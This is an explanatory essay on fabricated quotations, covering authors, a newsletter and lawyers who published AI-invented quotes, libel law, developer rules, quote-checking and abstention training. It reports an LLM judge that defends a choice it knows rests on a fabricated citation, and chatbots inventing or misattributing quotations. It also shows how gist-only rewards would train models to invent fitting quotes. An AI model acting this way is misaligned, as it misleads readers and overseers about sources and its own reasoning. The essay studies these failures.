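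A true claim with a fabricated source resembles an invented quotation that is in character and true in gist. Sharon Graham did object to the pay cuts, for example, but an answer might support this with words she never said. Authority bias would lead a judge to favour that answer. A judge that responded as Claude Haiku did to AuthorityBench might instead start to doubt that Graham had objected at all. No one has tested this directly, since the models in AuthorityBench were not choosing between answers.

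The wording of a citation mattered more than its prestige. A fabricated citation had about the same effect whether it named an elite journal or an obscure one. Opening the sentence with the citation, as in "According to", was the riskiest or second riskiest format in five of the seven models, while a bare surname and year was the safest in six. News answers often introduce quotations with "According to", but AuthorityBench contains academic citations and no speech, so these results may not hold for quotations from politicians.

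### Would a model excuse the quotation?

A limited search found no study that runs the experiments on gist truth or prefactual thought with models, or that asks models how wrong it is to misquote someone. It is therefore unknown whether a model would, like Helgason and Effron's participants, more readily forgive a friend for listing a false skill on a résumé after considering that the friend might learn it in a summer course. Research on related moral judgments gives mixed evidence on whether models would respond as people do.

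The study closest in method is *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), which repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others, and GPT-4 came closest overall. Even where the match was good, the models tended to show larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less.

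One of the eight concerned how people decide what caused an event. A leading explanation is that they imagine what would have happened otherwise. The same kind of thinking softened judgments of the story about the King bust. If models exaggerated this softening too, they might become more lenient than people after imagining how a falsehood could have been true. But deciding what caused an event is a different task from deciding how wrong a lie is, and the four models are now old.

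Other evidence suggests that models may be stricter than people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* reports that ChatGPT's moral ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. ChatGPT rated good and neutral actions more favourably than people did, and bad ones more harshly. One version gave only nine different scores and another gave 16, while the human ratings had 57. An experiment on excuses depends on small shifts in such ratings, so a model that gives the same score to situations people see as very different might show no effect of imagination simply because its scale is too coarse.

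Models may also disagree with people about why someone acted. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models and a group of people judged characters who reported something or kept silent. The models' average ratings of moral character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 when the human participants judged at first hand. But the models saw those who spoke up as more altruistic, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Handley-Miner and colleagues found that a source's intentions affect whether people call an inexact claim true. A model that assumes kind motives might therefore accept a loose quotation, although the characters in this study were not distorting information.

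However, models may give little weight to intent when they judge honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined models' reasons for calling a text deceptive or truthful. When they wrongly called a truthful text deceptive, their most common reason was that it misrepresented facts or science, so they tended to treat mistakes as lies. A model might therefore call a reporter deceptive for misremembering Graham's adjective, yet accept an accurate quotation used to mislead.

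When the same models missed real deception, their stated reasons were different and often included an honest tone, an expression of emotion, or a consistent and coherent account. A fabrication that fits its speaker could easily have all of these.

Two further studies asked models whether a lie was advisable. Rogers et al. (2024) asked six models and a group of people whether a robot should lie in high-risk and low-risk situations, and most of the models' answers resembled people's when the risk was high. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) varied how much there was to lose by being honest in a moral dilemma and recorded whether models recommended deception. It notes that a recommendation may not show what a model would do itself. A recommendation also would not show which answer a model would choose as a judge, when it must weigh a falsehood against the rest of the text.

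An example from Yin and colleagues shows that a judge can recognise a falsehood and still accept it. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's Lancet paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer was a hesitant statement that vaccination and autism are not linked. The wrong answer was that Wakefield had documented a link in 1998. The judge chose the wrong answer. When it reviewed its choice, it wrote that the research was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it found no bias because the wrong answer "more directly answers the question as posed".

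The paper in this example was real, though the journal later retracted it, and the judge was checking its verdict for bias, not weighing the ethics of a lie. Still, the example was typical of the cases that self-criticism failed to correct, in which the judge often recognised that a citation was fabricated and the claim false, then defended its verdict by saying the answer was relevant. Self-criticism corrected 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 original mistakes, while a warning given before it chose corrected 62.

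## What happens when invented quotations are published or filed in court?

A rater in an experiment usually spends a few minutes on an answer and loses little by choosing badly. Authors, editors and lawyers have more time to check a quotation and more to lose if it is false, but some have still published or filed invented ones. Their cases show how such quotations get past human checks and how people defend them after someone exposes them.

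### A book about truth

In May 2026 an imprint of BenBella Books published *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects people's sense of what is real. Rosenbaum directs the non-profit Sustainable Media Center and, as Knibbs notes in *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain* (2026), has a master's degree in "truth" from New York University. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa wrote the foreword, and Wired printed an excerpt.

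Five days after publication, New York Times reporter Benjamin Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, a US military research agency. The resulting article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, reports more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections the Times reviewed. Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research, writing and editing.

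One quotation, credited to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, compares a language model to a mirror that reflects people's morality back at them, "polished and articulate, but ultimately empty behind the surface". Swisher told the Times that she "never said that", and added, "I also sound like I have a stick up my butt, according to ChatGPT." She also objected to the quotation's pompous style, but not to the opinion it expressed.

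Rosenbaum's book quotes *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, as claiming that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth" but are how people construct it. Barrett replied that the two quotations attributed to her do not appear in her book "and they are also wrong". She does not consider emotions to be reactions, and she tends to avoid the concept of truth. Someone who knows only the book's title might still find the invented lines typical of her. An invented quotation can therefore fit a speaker's public image while contradicting her work, and only a reader who knows the work well would notice.

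Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, was more forgiving. The book accurately quoted him as calling efforts to undermine truth "a form of ideological supremacy". It also quoted him as saying the aim of those efforts was "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value", a phrase he did not think he had ever used. He called the ideas "concordant with my work" and thought the description would be acceptable without the quotation marks.

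Another quotation was real but attributed to the wrong source. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said it in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. She told the Times that it looked like "either an AI hallucination or a misattributed quote", so she may not have recognised her own words at first. If speakers are unsure what they have said, an editor is unlikely to detect an invented quotation by judging whether it sounds like them.

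#### How the quotations survived editing

By October, Rosenbaum's count had risen to 26. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, during which editors and proofreaders challenged some of the citations. He recalls that the early AI errors, including dead links, false identification codes for academic papers, and quotations with no source, were easy to catch. But some of the errors that "read cleanly" survived.

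This plausibly explains how fitting quotations get past editors. An editor can check a link in seconds, but checking a quotation from a book means finding the book and searching it. The editor has no reason to do that when the quotation suits both its speaker and the author's argument. The number of tracked changes shows how much the text changed, but not whether anyone opened Barrett's book.

Rosenbaum is also an interested party, because he has a reputation to repair. He accepts responsibility, but he also writes that the AI "felt it knew better" and "fixed" some quotations, as if the software had meddled on purpose. In the same article he asks ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and prints its reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI", although a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that makes it.

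According to Rosenbaum, organisers cancelled events and a podcast dropped a recorded episode. In his first statement, he had maintained that the errors "do not, in fact, diminish the larger questions that the book raises". *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), Rosenbaum's column in MediaPost, includes a more radical defence from Fuller, who has written a book on post-truth and was interviewed for Rosenbaum's book. Fuller suggests that AI's mixing and matching of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". Both men appeal to a broader message, as participants did in the experiments on gist truth, but neither is a neutral observer.

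### Quotations taken from a summary

*Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article by one of the people misquoted, describes a similar case in Europe. Peter Vandermeersch had been editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and chief executive of the Irish division of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis. He then became its "Journalism and Society fellow", a role that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms.

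Vandermeersch wrote in a Substack newsletter about the review's special issue on the future of journalism and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance reporter, could not find the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. He checked the rest of the newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

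Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports, trusted the summaries and worked from them. He admitted that he had attributed words to people that he should have presented as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. This explanation resembles McIntyre's suggestion of removing the quotation marks, but it holds only if each speaker had said something to paraphrase. The article's author replies that "these words could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist".

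She had spent some time looking for an occasion when she might have said something about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary pointed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject. She still writes only that she had not said the words anywhere "as far as I can tell". People who speak often in public cannot remember every remark, and the more a false quotation sounds like them, the harder it is to deny confidently.

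### When is an altered quotation libellous?

Janet Malcolm defended her quotations from Jeffrey Masson in much the same way as Vandermeersch. According to *Masson v. Malcolm et al*, an encyclopedia entry on the trials, she argued that some were not his exact words but captured the essence of his meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in 1991, when it held that an altered quotation is false only if the alteration materially changes its meaning.

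The table shows how the Court applied this test to four of the six disputed passages by asking whether a jury could find a material change.

| Printed as Masson's words | Closest words on tape | Possible material change? |
|---|---|---|
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| Freud's house would have been "a place of sex, women, fun" | The library was priceless; elsewhere, he and a friend would have "great parties" there | Yes |
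| He did not know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because he really believed it | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived" after Freud | "Analysis stands or falls with me now" | Yes |

The last passage is close to an in-character fabrication. On the tape, Malcolm told Masson that his real remark was "a very grandiose thing to say". The invented boast fits a man who talked like that, but the Court did not treat this fit as a defence.

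The Court pointed out that readers tend to believe a quotation that makes its speaker look bad, because people seldom admit to arrogance or a crime without good reason. A reviewer in the Boston Globe had called Masson a "grandiose egotist" and stressed that this judgment came from "his own words", not from Malcolm. Many of those words were genuine, and the tapes confirmed several passages that Masson had originally disputed. But if invented quotations helped form a reader's picture of someone, they will seem to fit that picture.

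A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must also prove that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A writer is reckless if they seriously doubted the statement or were highly aware that it was probably false, so carelessness is not enough. This could protect a writer who copied a false quotation from a chatbot and never suspected it was false. Barrett could show that the quotations invented for her misstate her views, but to win a libel case she would also have to show that they damaged her reputation and that Rosenbaum had doubted them.

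### Invented quotations in legal briefs

Judges are much less tolerant of invented quotations from other judges. Lawyers quote earlier decisions in their briefs to show a court what the law is, and several have filed quotations that an AI tool made up.

APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a compilation by an American public transport association, reprints the leading California opinion, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two properties over unpaid wages and commission. She lost, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. His opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, and the Court of Appeal found that 21 were fabricated.

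Most of the cases existed, so checking only their names would not have exposed the invented quotations. The quotations also sounded like something a judge would write, and they suited the lawyer's argument. One credited a real decision with the principle that courts should not postpone a hearing "to facilitate procedural maneuvers", but that decision does not discuss postponements. The court cited another judge's observation that such inventions are more likely when little or no real authority meets the user's request.

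Mostafavi wrote drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, but he did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. The opposing lawyers apparently missed the fabrications too, until the court pointed them out. The court refused to award them costs, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications.

Mostafavi argued that his legal authorities "remain sound regardless of citation format irregularities" and that he should be allowed to correct the briefs. The court rejected this in September 2025 and ordered him to pay $10,000. It found Noland's arguments wholly without merit, and ruled that even if real, uncited cases supported her, they would not excuse the fake citations, because finding the law that supports a client is the lawyer's job, not the court's.

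#### Removing the quotation marks

Earlier that year, Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dealt with a motion from Daniel Jaiyong An, who was representing himself and wanted the other side ordered to hand over evidence (Will, 2025, *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*). The motion quoted a decision as stating that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." Will searched a database of state and federal cases for the sentence and found it only in An's own motion. The decision he cited was about an arrest warrant.

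An replied that some quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim" but that the principles were "directly relevant and on point". Will found this untrue because the cited cases did not contain those principles. She had been inclined to let a self-represented litigant try again, but his reply led her to deny the motion with prejudice, which meant he could not simply file it again.

A lawyer at a large firm made a similar argument in 2026, in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees described in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). On 27 January, the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from erroneous statements of law but kept the statements. A day later, he insisted that the authorities were real and "support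 the arguments advanced".

One of the statements that remained, now without quotation marks, was that Delaware courts recognise that people who manage an entity on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake in it. The brief cited a decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, which does not contain this idea, so the statement was still false as a paraphrase.

On 2 February, Will rejected the defendants' objections and upheld the earlier ruling in favour of Rollo's clients, the plaintiffs, but she put off deciding what to do about the false citations. In July she ordered Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that they apologised and asked her not to. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau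 of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a trial of an AI search tool, and had left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. It also describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not disclose that an AI tool had produced its fabricated quotations. Justice Department investigators found that the prosecutor had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

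These rulings differ from *Masson* because libel law protects reputations, which a reworded quotation with the same meaning does not damage. But a court relies on an earlier decision because a particular court made it. If that court never stated the rule, the citation gives no support, even if the rule is sensible or another court has adopted it. McIntyre could accept a paraphrase because the ideas were his, whereas the case Rollo cited did not contain the idea in his brief.

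None of the three legal disputes involves a lawyer who invented a quotation for a point that the cited case does make, which is where the defence would be strongest. The duty to verify citations would still apply then, but a judge might impose a lighter penalty.

### Why cases do not give an error rate

These cases show that fitting quotations can get past experienced people, but not how often this happens. Rosenbaum's 26 failures can't be turned into a rate, because his book's 400 or more citations are not all quotations and the number that are is unknown. Vandermeersch's 15 posts are 28 per cent of his newsletter, but Van den Bos examined it because he was already suspicious. Mostafavi's brief became the subject of a published warning because nearly all its quotations were false. The EBU and BBC audit is a better guide to frequency because journalists checked a large set of answers without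 waiting for a complaint.

The cases may also be a poor guide to how well invented quotations fit their speakers, because the exposed ones may be less convincing, on average, than those that remain in print. Mullin's first question concerned an unnamed researcher, whom readers would find hard to trace, and the Delaware defendants had a financial reason to check their opponents' citations. People may never check an invented remark that flatters its speaker and matches what everyone expects.

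### What a correction achieves

Rosenbaum promised to correct future editions of his book, and has since quoted Swisher accurately after confirming the words with her. Copies of the first edition still contain the old quotation, and many of its readers will never see the correction. Even readers who accept a correction may not return to what they believed before.

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured this lasting effect in experiments with imaginary companies. In the main experiment, 1,500 participants learned that analysts had rated each company positively or negatively and that every share of positive ratings was equally likely. They then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it, and estimated the share of positive ratings. After learning whether the recommendation was about this company or a different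 one, they estimated the share again. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

A participant who knows nothing about a company should guess 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, one genuine positive recommendation should raise the guess to about 67 per cent. If the recommendation turns out to be about another company, the guess should return to 50, whether or not a story came with it. On average, estimates stayed about 1 percentage point away from 50 when there was no story and 4.2 points away when there was one. The discredited story therefore still had about a quarter of the influence a genuine recommendation should have.

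The effect persisted when the correction appeared on the same screen as the question, when participants had to confirm that they had read it, and even when they knew before reading the story that it was irrelevant, so they had not overlooked the correction. Musolff and colleagues argue that a story makes people imagine the company, and that the picture remains after they discard the information. When participants described a company aloud, their tone of voice reflected a discredited story about twice as strongly as a discredited recommendation. They were also more confident after false stories, although their estimates were less accurate.

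About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. The rest came from people who knew it had influenced them but did not fully correct for it. A reader who sincerely says "I know she never said it, so I'm ignoring it" may still be influenced.

The extra effect disappeared when the researchers replaced stories that praised or criticised the company with more neutral ones. If quotations work the same way, a boast like the one Malcolm attributed to Masson should leave a stronger impression than a bland sentence from a council press office. People might believe the bland quotation more readily at first but also discard it more easily.

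The comparison has limits. Participants knew nothing else about the companies, whereas readers usually have an opinion of a public figure before they see a false quotation. The stories were discredited because they concerned another company, which is more like misattribution than invention. The researchers also measured opinions of a company, not beliefs about who said what. But every participant saw a clear correction immediately, so the effect could be larger for readers who see a correction months later.

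Whether the lasting impression from a fake quotation does harm depends on whether its gist is accurate. McIntyre does, by his own account, worry about truth losing its value to society, so a reader who continues to believe this is right about his views. But a reader who still associates Barrett with the invented theory of emotions is wrong about her work, and a correction would reveal this only if it explained what she thinks as well as saying that the quotation was fake.

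## What keeps a model to a person's real words?

Correcting a false quotation removes only part of its influence, so it is better to stop the quotation before it reaches a reader. Developers write rules about what a model may make up, and they can add technical measures that find a speaker's real words, check quotations or leave them out. The rules on honesty deal mainly with deliberate invention, such as a speech that a user requests. Nobody asked for the false quotations in the news audit, so preventing them depends more on the technical measures.

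### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. It does not count a mock speech as a lie, because the user and the model both know that the words are invented. But this reasoning does not cover someone who later sees the speech online without a label.

Anthropic protects such readers more directly in Claude's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation in its apps. In the September version, published in English on Anthropic's Korean page *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Claude "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". It also avoids creative writing about real, named public figures. An earlier prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts* has nearly the same wording.

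Under this rule, Claude should not write a campaign leaflet with an invented quotation from the mayor, even if the user knows it is invented. The leaflet is meant to persuade voters, who will probably think the quotation is real. The rule is about which requests to decline, so it does not cover a quotation that Claude gets wrong while trying to answer a factual question.

The same prompt tells Claude not to copy out lyrics, poetry or even short extracts from books and articles. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that this section is new and suspects it is a response to a lawsuit by music publishers. Read literally, the section would require Claude to paraphrase Sharon Graham's words from a BBC article instead of quoting them.

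Anthropic may treat news quotations differently in instructions it does not publish. When Willison questioned Claude about its instructions, it described unpublished sections, including guidelines on web search and citation. The only source for these sections is Claude's own account, but Willison found it convincing because Claude also described rules for ending a conversation that were missing from the published prompt.

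OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making untrue statements or by withholding important information. An invention is not a lie if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The approved answer attributes invented unemployment and inflation figures to the Ministry of Finance. These figures would mislead anyone who saw them outside the satire.

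A user or developer can override this default with an explicit instruction. OpenAI notes that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, which are separate from the Model Spec. The honesty rule alone therefore seems to allow the mayor's leaflet, which Anthropic's prompt discourages. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a later revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

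OpenAI's rules on accuracy and uncertainty are more relevant to mistakes. They rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Models should also leave out inessential details they are unsure of. The exact wording of a remark is often inessential. Someone who asks why refuse collectors went on strike needs to know that their union objected to pay cuts, but not necessarily which adjective Graham used.

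One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the problem of quotation. It concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a program calculates from a piece of text. The code for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say it is not sure and recommend a tool, and OpenAI counts a wrong code as a violation even if the model introduces it with "I believe".

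Models can similarly recall famous quotations more reliably than obscure ones. A nearly correct quotation is still not the speaker's words, but unlike a nearly correct code, which is useless, it may convey the right gist, so the error is easier to overlook or excuse.

OpenAI's examples do not always meet a high standard of sourcing. In one, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer briefly quotes an unnamed 1930s leaflet. OpenAI describes this answer as factual and clearly marked, but a reader could not trace the leaflet from the details given. The example illustrates a rule about extremism, so OpenAI may not have had sourcing in mind.

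### Finding the source before quoting

The most common technical remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input before the model answers. This should help with quotations, which are hard to recall mainly because the exact words may have appeared only once or twice in the training text.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on linking models' text to evidence. Of the approaches that use outside sources, 58 per cent retrieve them before the model writes. Standard retrieval does not link each statement to its source, so developers have to add a way to do that. It also does not force the model to copy the source's wording. A model with "savage" in its input still chooses each word by probability and may write "drastic" instead.

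In the news audit, Perplexity altered the European Parliament's sentence even though the ZDF article it used had the correct wording. Better searching would therefore not have prevented the error.

In another 18 per cent of these approaches, the model writes its answer first and a program then looks for sources to support it. This order is risky for quotations. If a model invents a quotation in which Graham complains about pay, the search will probably find an article in which she does complain about pay, and a link to that article would make the invented wording look checked.

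In a further 20 per cent, the user supplies the document, so the model doesn't have to search for it but may still misreport it. Peter Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries of reports, and he published words that nobody could find in the original.

If an assistant may quote only pages it has retrieved, it must leave out genuine remarks that are behind a paywall or that no page preserves. It can also retrieve the wrong page. According to the EBU, when the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. An accurate quotation from an old page could still mislead readers about what the speaker thinks now.

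Researchers have studied citation far more than quotation. In a review of work up to February 2025, Schreieder and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the papers dealt with citing sources and only 13 per cent with quoting them. As evidence, 43 per cent of the systems pointed to a whole document, 40 per cent to a paragraph and only 12 per cent to a sentence. A reader given a link to a whole document still has to search it for the quoted words. The number of papers rose from 28 in 2023 to 96 in 2024.

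### Matching the words

A program can do that search for the reader. It looks for the exact text inside an answer's quotation marks in the article that the answer cites. The quotation passes if the program finds a match, usually ignoring trivial differences such as extra spaces or curly instead of straight quotation marks.

The table applies this check to three quotations: what Perplexity should have written about Graham, what it wrote instead, and ChatGPT's quotation about the minerals deal, in the EBU's English wording.

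| Quotation | Speaker named in the answer | Cited article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | Sharon Graham | Same words, same speaker | Passes, correctly |
| "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" | Sharon Graham | Different words, similar meaning | Fails, correctly |
| "balanced and fair" | Volodymyr Zelensky | Same words, but Yulia Svyrydenko said them | Passes, wrongly |

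The second quotation keeps Graham's meaning but fails because the program compares only characters. Accepting near matches, to allow for reporters tidying up speech, would be unreliable because the number of matching words is a poor guide to meaning. Perplexity's version of Graham's remark shares five of its ten words with the original, in the same positions, and keeps the gist. Its version of the Parliament's sentence apparently shares 17 of its 19 words but changes the meaning. A program that accepted anything with an 80 per cent match would therefore reject the Graham quotation and accept the Parliament one.

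The third quotation passes because the program never checks who spoke. To catch it, the program would also have to identify whom the article credits with the words. This is easy if a name comes right after the quotation, but harder if the article has only "she said" and mentions several women. Checking that the supposed speaker's name appears somewhere in the article would probably not help here, since most articles about a Ukrainian minerals deal would mention Zelensky.

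An attribution can identify the right speaker but describe them misleadingly. Perplexity attributed a remark about Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US vice president JD Vance. The EBU classes this as misleading attribution, although the quote itself may have been accurate.

Ignoring quotation marks altogether would cause a different error. Several outlets had reported that Justin Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only the adjective. A program that removed the marks before searching would find "stupid trade war" in such an article and accept ChatGPT's misquotation. The program should accept a match only if all the words are inside quotation marks in the article too.

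The program must also search the right document. The Delaware judge Lori Will found Daniel Jaiyong An's false quotation in a legal database, but only in his own motion, so a program that accepted a match anywhere would have passed it. A program that checked the cited decision would have rejected it, and the same check would have caught the quotations that a California court found to be fabricated in Amir Mostafavi's brief. Checking the source doesn't help if the source itself contains an invented quotation. Anyone who quotes Kara Swisher from the first edition of Steven Rosenbaum's book may copy an invented line exactly.

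The main drawback of exact matching is that it rejects some good quotations. The audit covered 14 languages, and a faithful translation of a remark will never match the original character by character. An accurate transcript will also fail to match if the cited article tidied the speaker's grammar. An assistant with a strict check would have to paraphrase these remarks or mark them clearly as translations.

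Developers can avoid copying errors by having the model select a passage and an ordinary program paste it into the answer. The model may still choose the wrong passage or end it before an important qualification.

Quotations are simplest to check when a model edits a draft, because a program can compare them before and after the edit. OpenAI tells its models to change only the parts of a text that the user asks them to change, but a model could easily read a request to "enhance" a legal brief as including its quotations. The program could list every quotation the model altered or added, for a lawyer to check against the original decisions.

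### Using paraphrase instead

When a quotation fails the check, a writer can remove the quotation marks and report the remark indirectly, but only if the speaker expressed the idea. "Graham attacked the pay cuts" is true whichever adjective she used. But when Richard Rollo removed the quotation marks from false statements of law in his brief, the statements were still false.

The audit also includes invented paraphrases. ChatGPT wrote that Janne Toivonen, a reporter for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, had described how Viktor Orbán concentrated power by, among other things, weakening the independence of the judiciary. Yle's evaluator said the cited article does not mention the judiciary. Many of Orbán's critics make this point, so few readers would doubt that Toivonen had made it too. A program that checks only text inside quotation marks would skip ChatGPT's sentence.

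Models can also attribute a paraphrase to the wrong source or to no one. Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In another answer, it took remarks about NATO from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra and presented them as facts. The EBU treats both as failures to separate opinion from fact.

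A paraphrase therefore needs a separate check that the source supports the claim and credits it to the same person. Comparing the texts character by character cannot settle this, so a person or a model judge has to read both and decide whether they mean the same thing. Either may accept a plausible addition. A one-word change can matter. For example, a Spanish source suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "preparation", ChatGPT wrote that he lacked "experience", and the evaluator considered the difference very relevant.

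Paraphrase also loses some information. For example, readers can tell how angry Graham was from her use of "savage". An assistant that always paraphrased would never misquote anyone, but it would make many speakers sound alike.

### Rewarding a model for not answering

When an assistant has neither a source nor a reliable memory of what a person said, the best answer is that it does not know. To train a model to give this answer, developers repeatedly ask it questions with known answers. They reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and score abstentions in between. OpenAI's ranking uses this order, but training also needs a number for each outcome, and those numbers determine when the model should guess rather than abstain.

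Suppose, as a made-up example, that a correct quotation earns 2 points, a correct paraphrase 1 point and an abstention nothing. A wrong paraphrase costs 1 point and a false quotation costs 4. If the model is 95 per cent sure of the gist of a remark, a paraphrase earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points on average. If *p* is its chance of getting every word right, a quotation earns

2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4

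This is more than 0.90 only if *p* is above about 0.82. To reach that on a twenty-word remark, the model would have to get each word right about 99 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If it got each word right 90 per cent of the time, it would get the whole remark right only 12 per cent of the time, and quoting would score about −3.3 points on average. Under these scores, a model should paraphrase most remarks from memory and quote only very familiar lines.

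The result depends on strict marking. If the marker checked only the gist, a quotation with the right gist would earn 2 points even if the words were invented. Quoting would then earn 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.70 points on average, almost twice as much as an honest paraphrase, and training would encourage the model to invent quotations that fit the person. Abstention training for quotations therefore also needs a word-for-word check.

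In the *KARL* experiments, models stopped abstaining when the reward gave no credit for it. But a more cautious model also withholds some right answers. Berman and colleagues' attribution test gives a rough idea of this tradeoff, although they changed the request and not the training. When they asked GPT-5.1 for the context of a quotation instead of its author, the model's wrong names fell by 31.1 percentage points and its right names by 13.7, or about 2.3 fewer wrong names for every right one lost.

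On these figures, losing some right names to avoid wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong name does more than about 0.44 times as much harm as a right name does good (13.7/31.1). A lawyer or a journalist would probably accept that trade-off, while someone trying to win a pub quiz would not. GPT-5.1 was no better than chance at choosing which names to withhold, so training could improve the trade-off. A model that could distinguish the authors it would name correctly from those it would get wrong would lose fewer right answers for the same reduction in wrong ones.

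Developers also worry about models that abstain too readily. OpenAI counts it as a violation if a model responds to a difficult maths problem by saying only that it is too hard. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI also rejects a reply that says only that the reasons are speculation. The approved answer gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. An assistant could treat a missing quotation similarly, by describing the speaker's known position, linking to a source and saying that it has not found the exact words.

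Such an answer might also please users more than a bare "I don't know". In an experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants usually chose a false answer over an admission of ignorance, and votes like theirs could undo a model's training to abstain. But those participants were not offered a third option that was both honest and informative.
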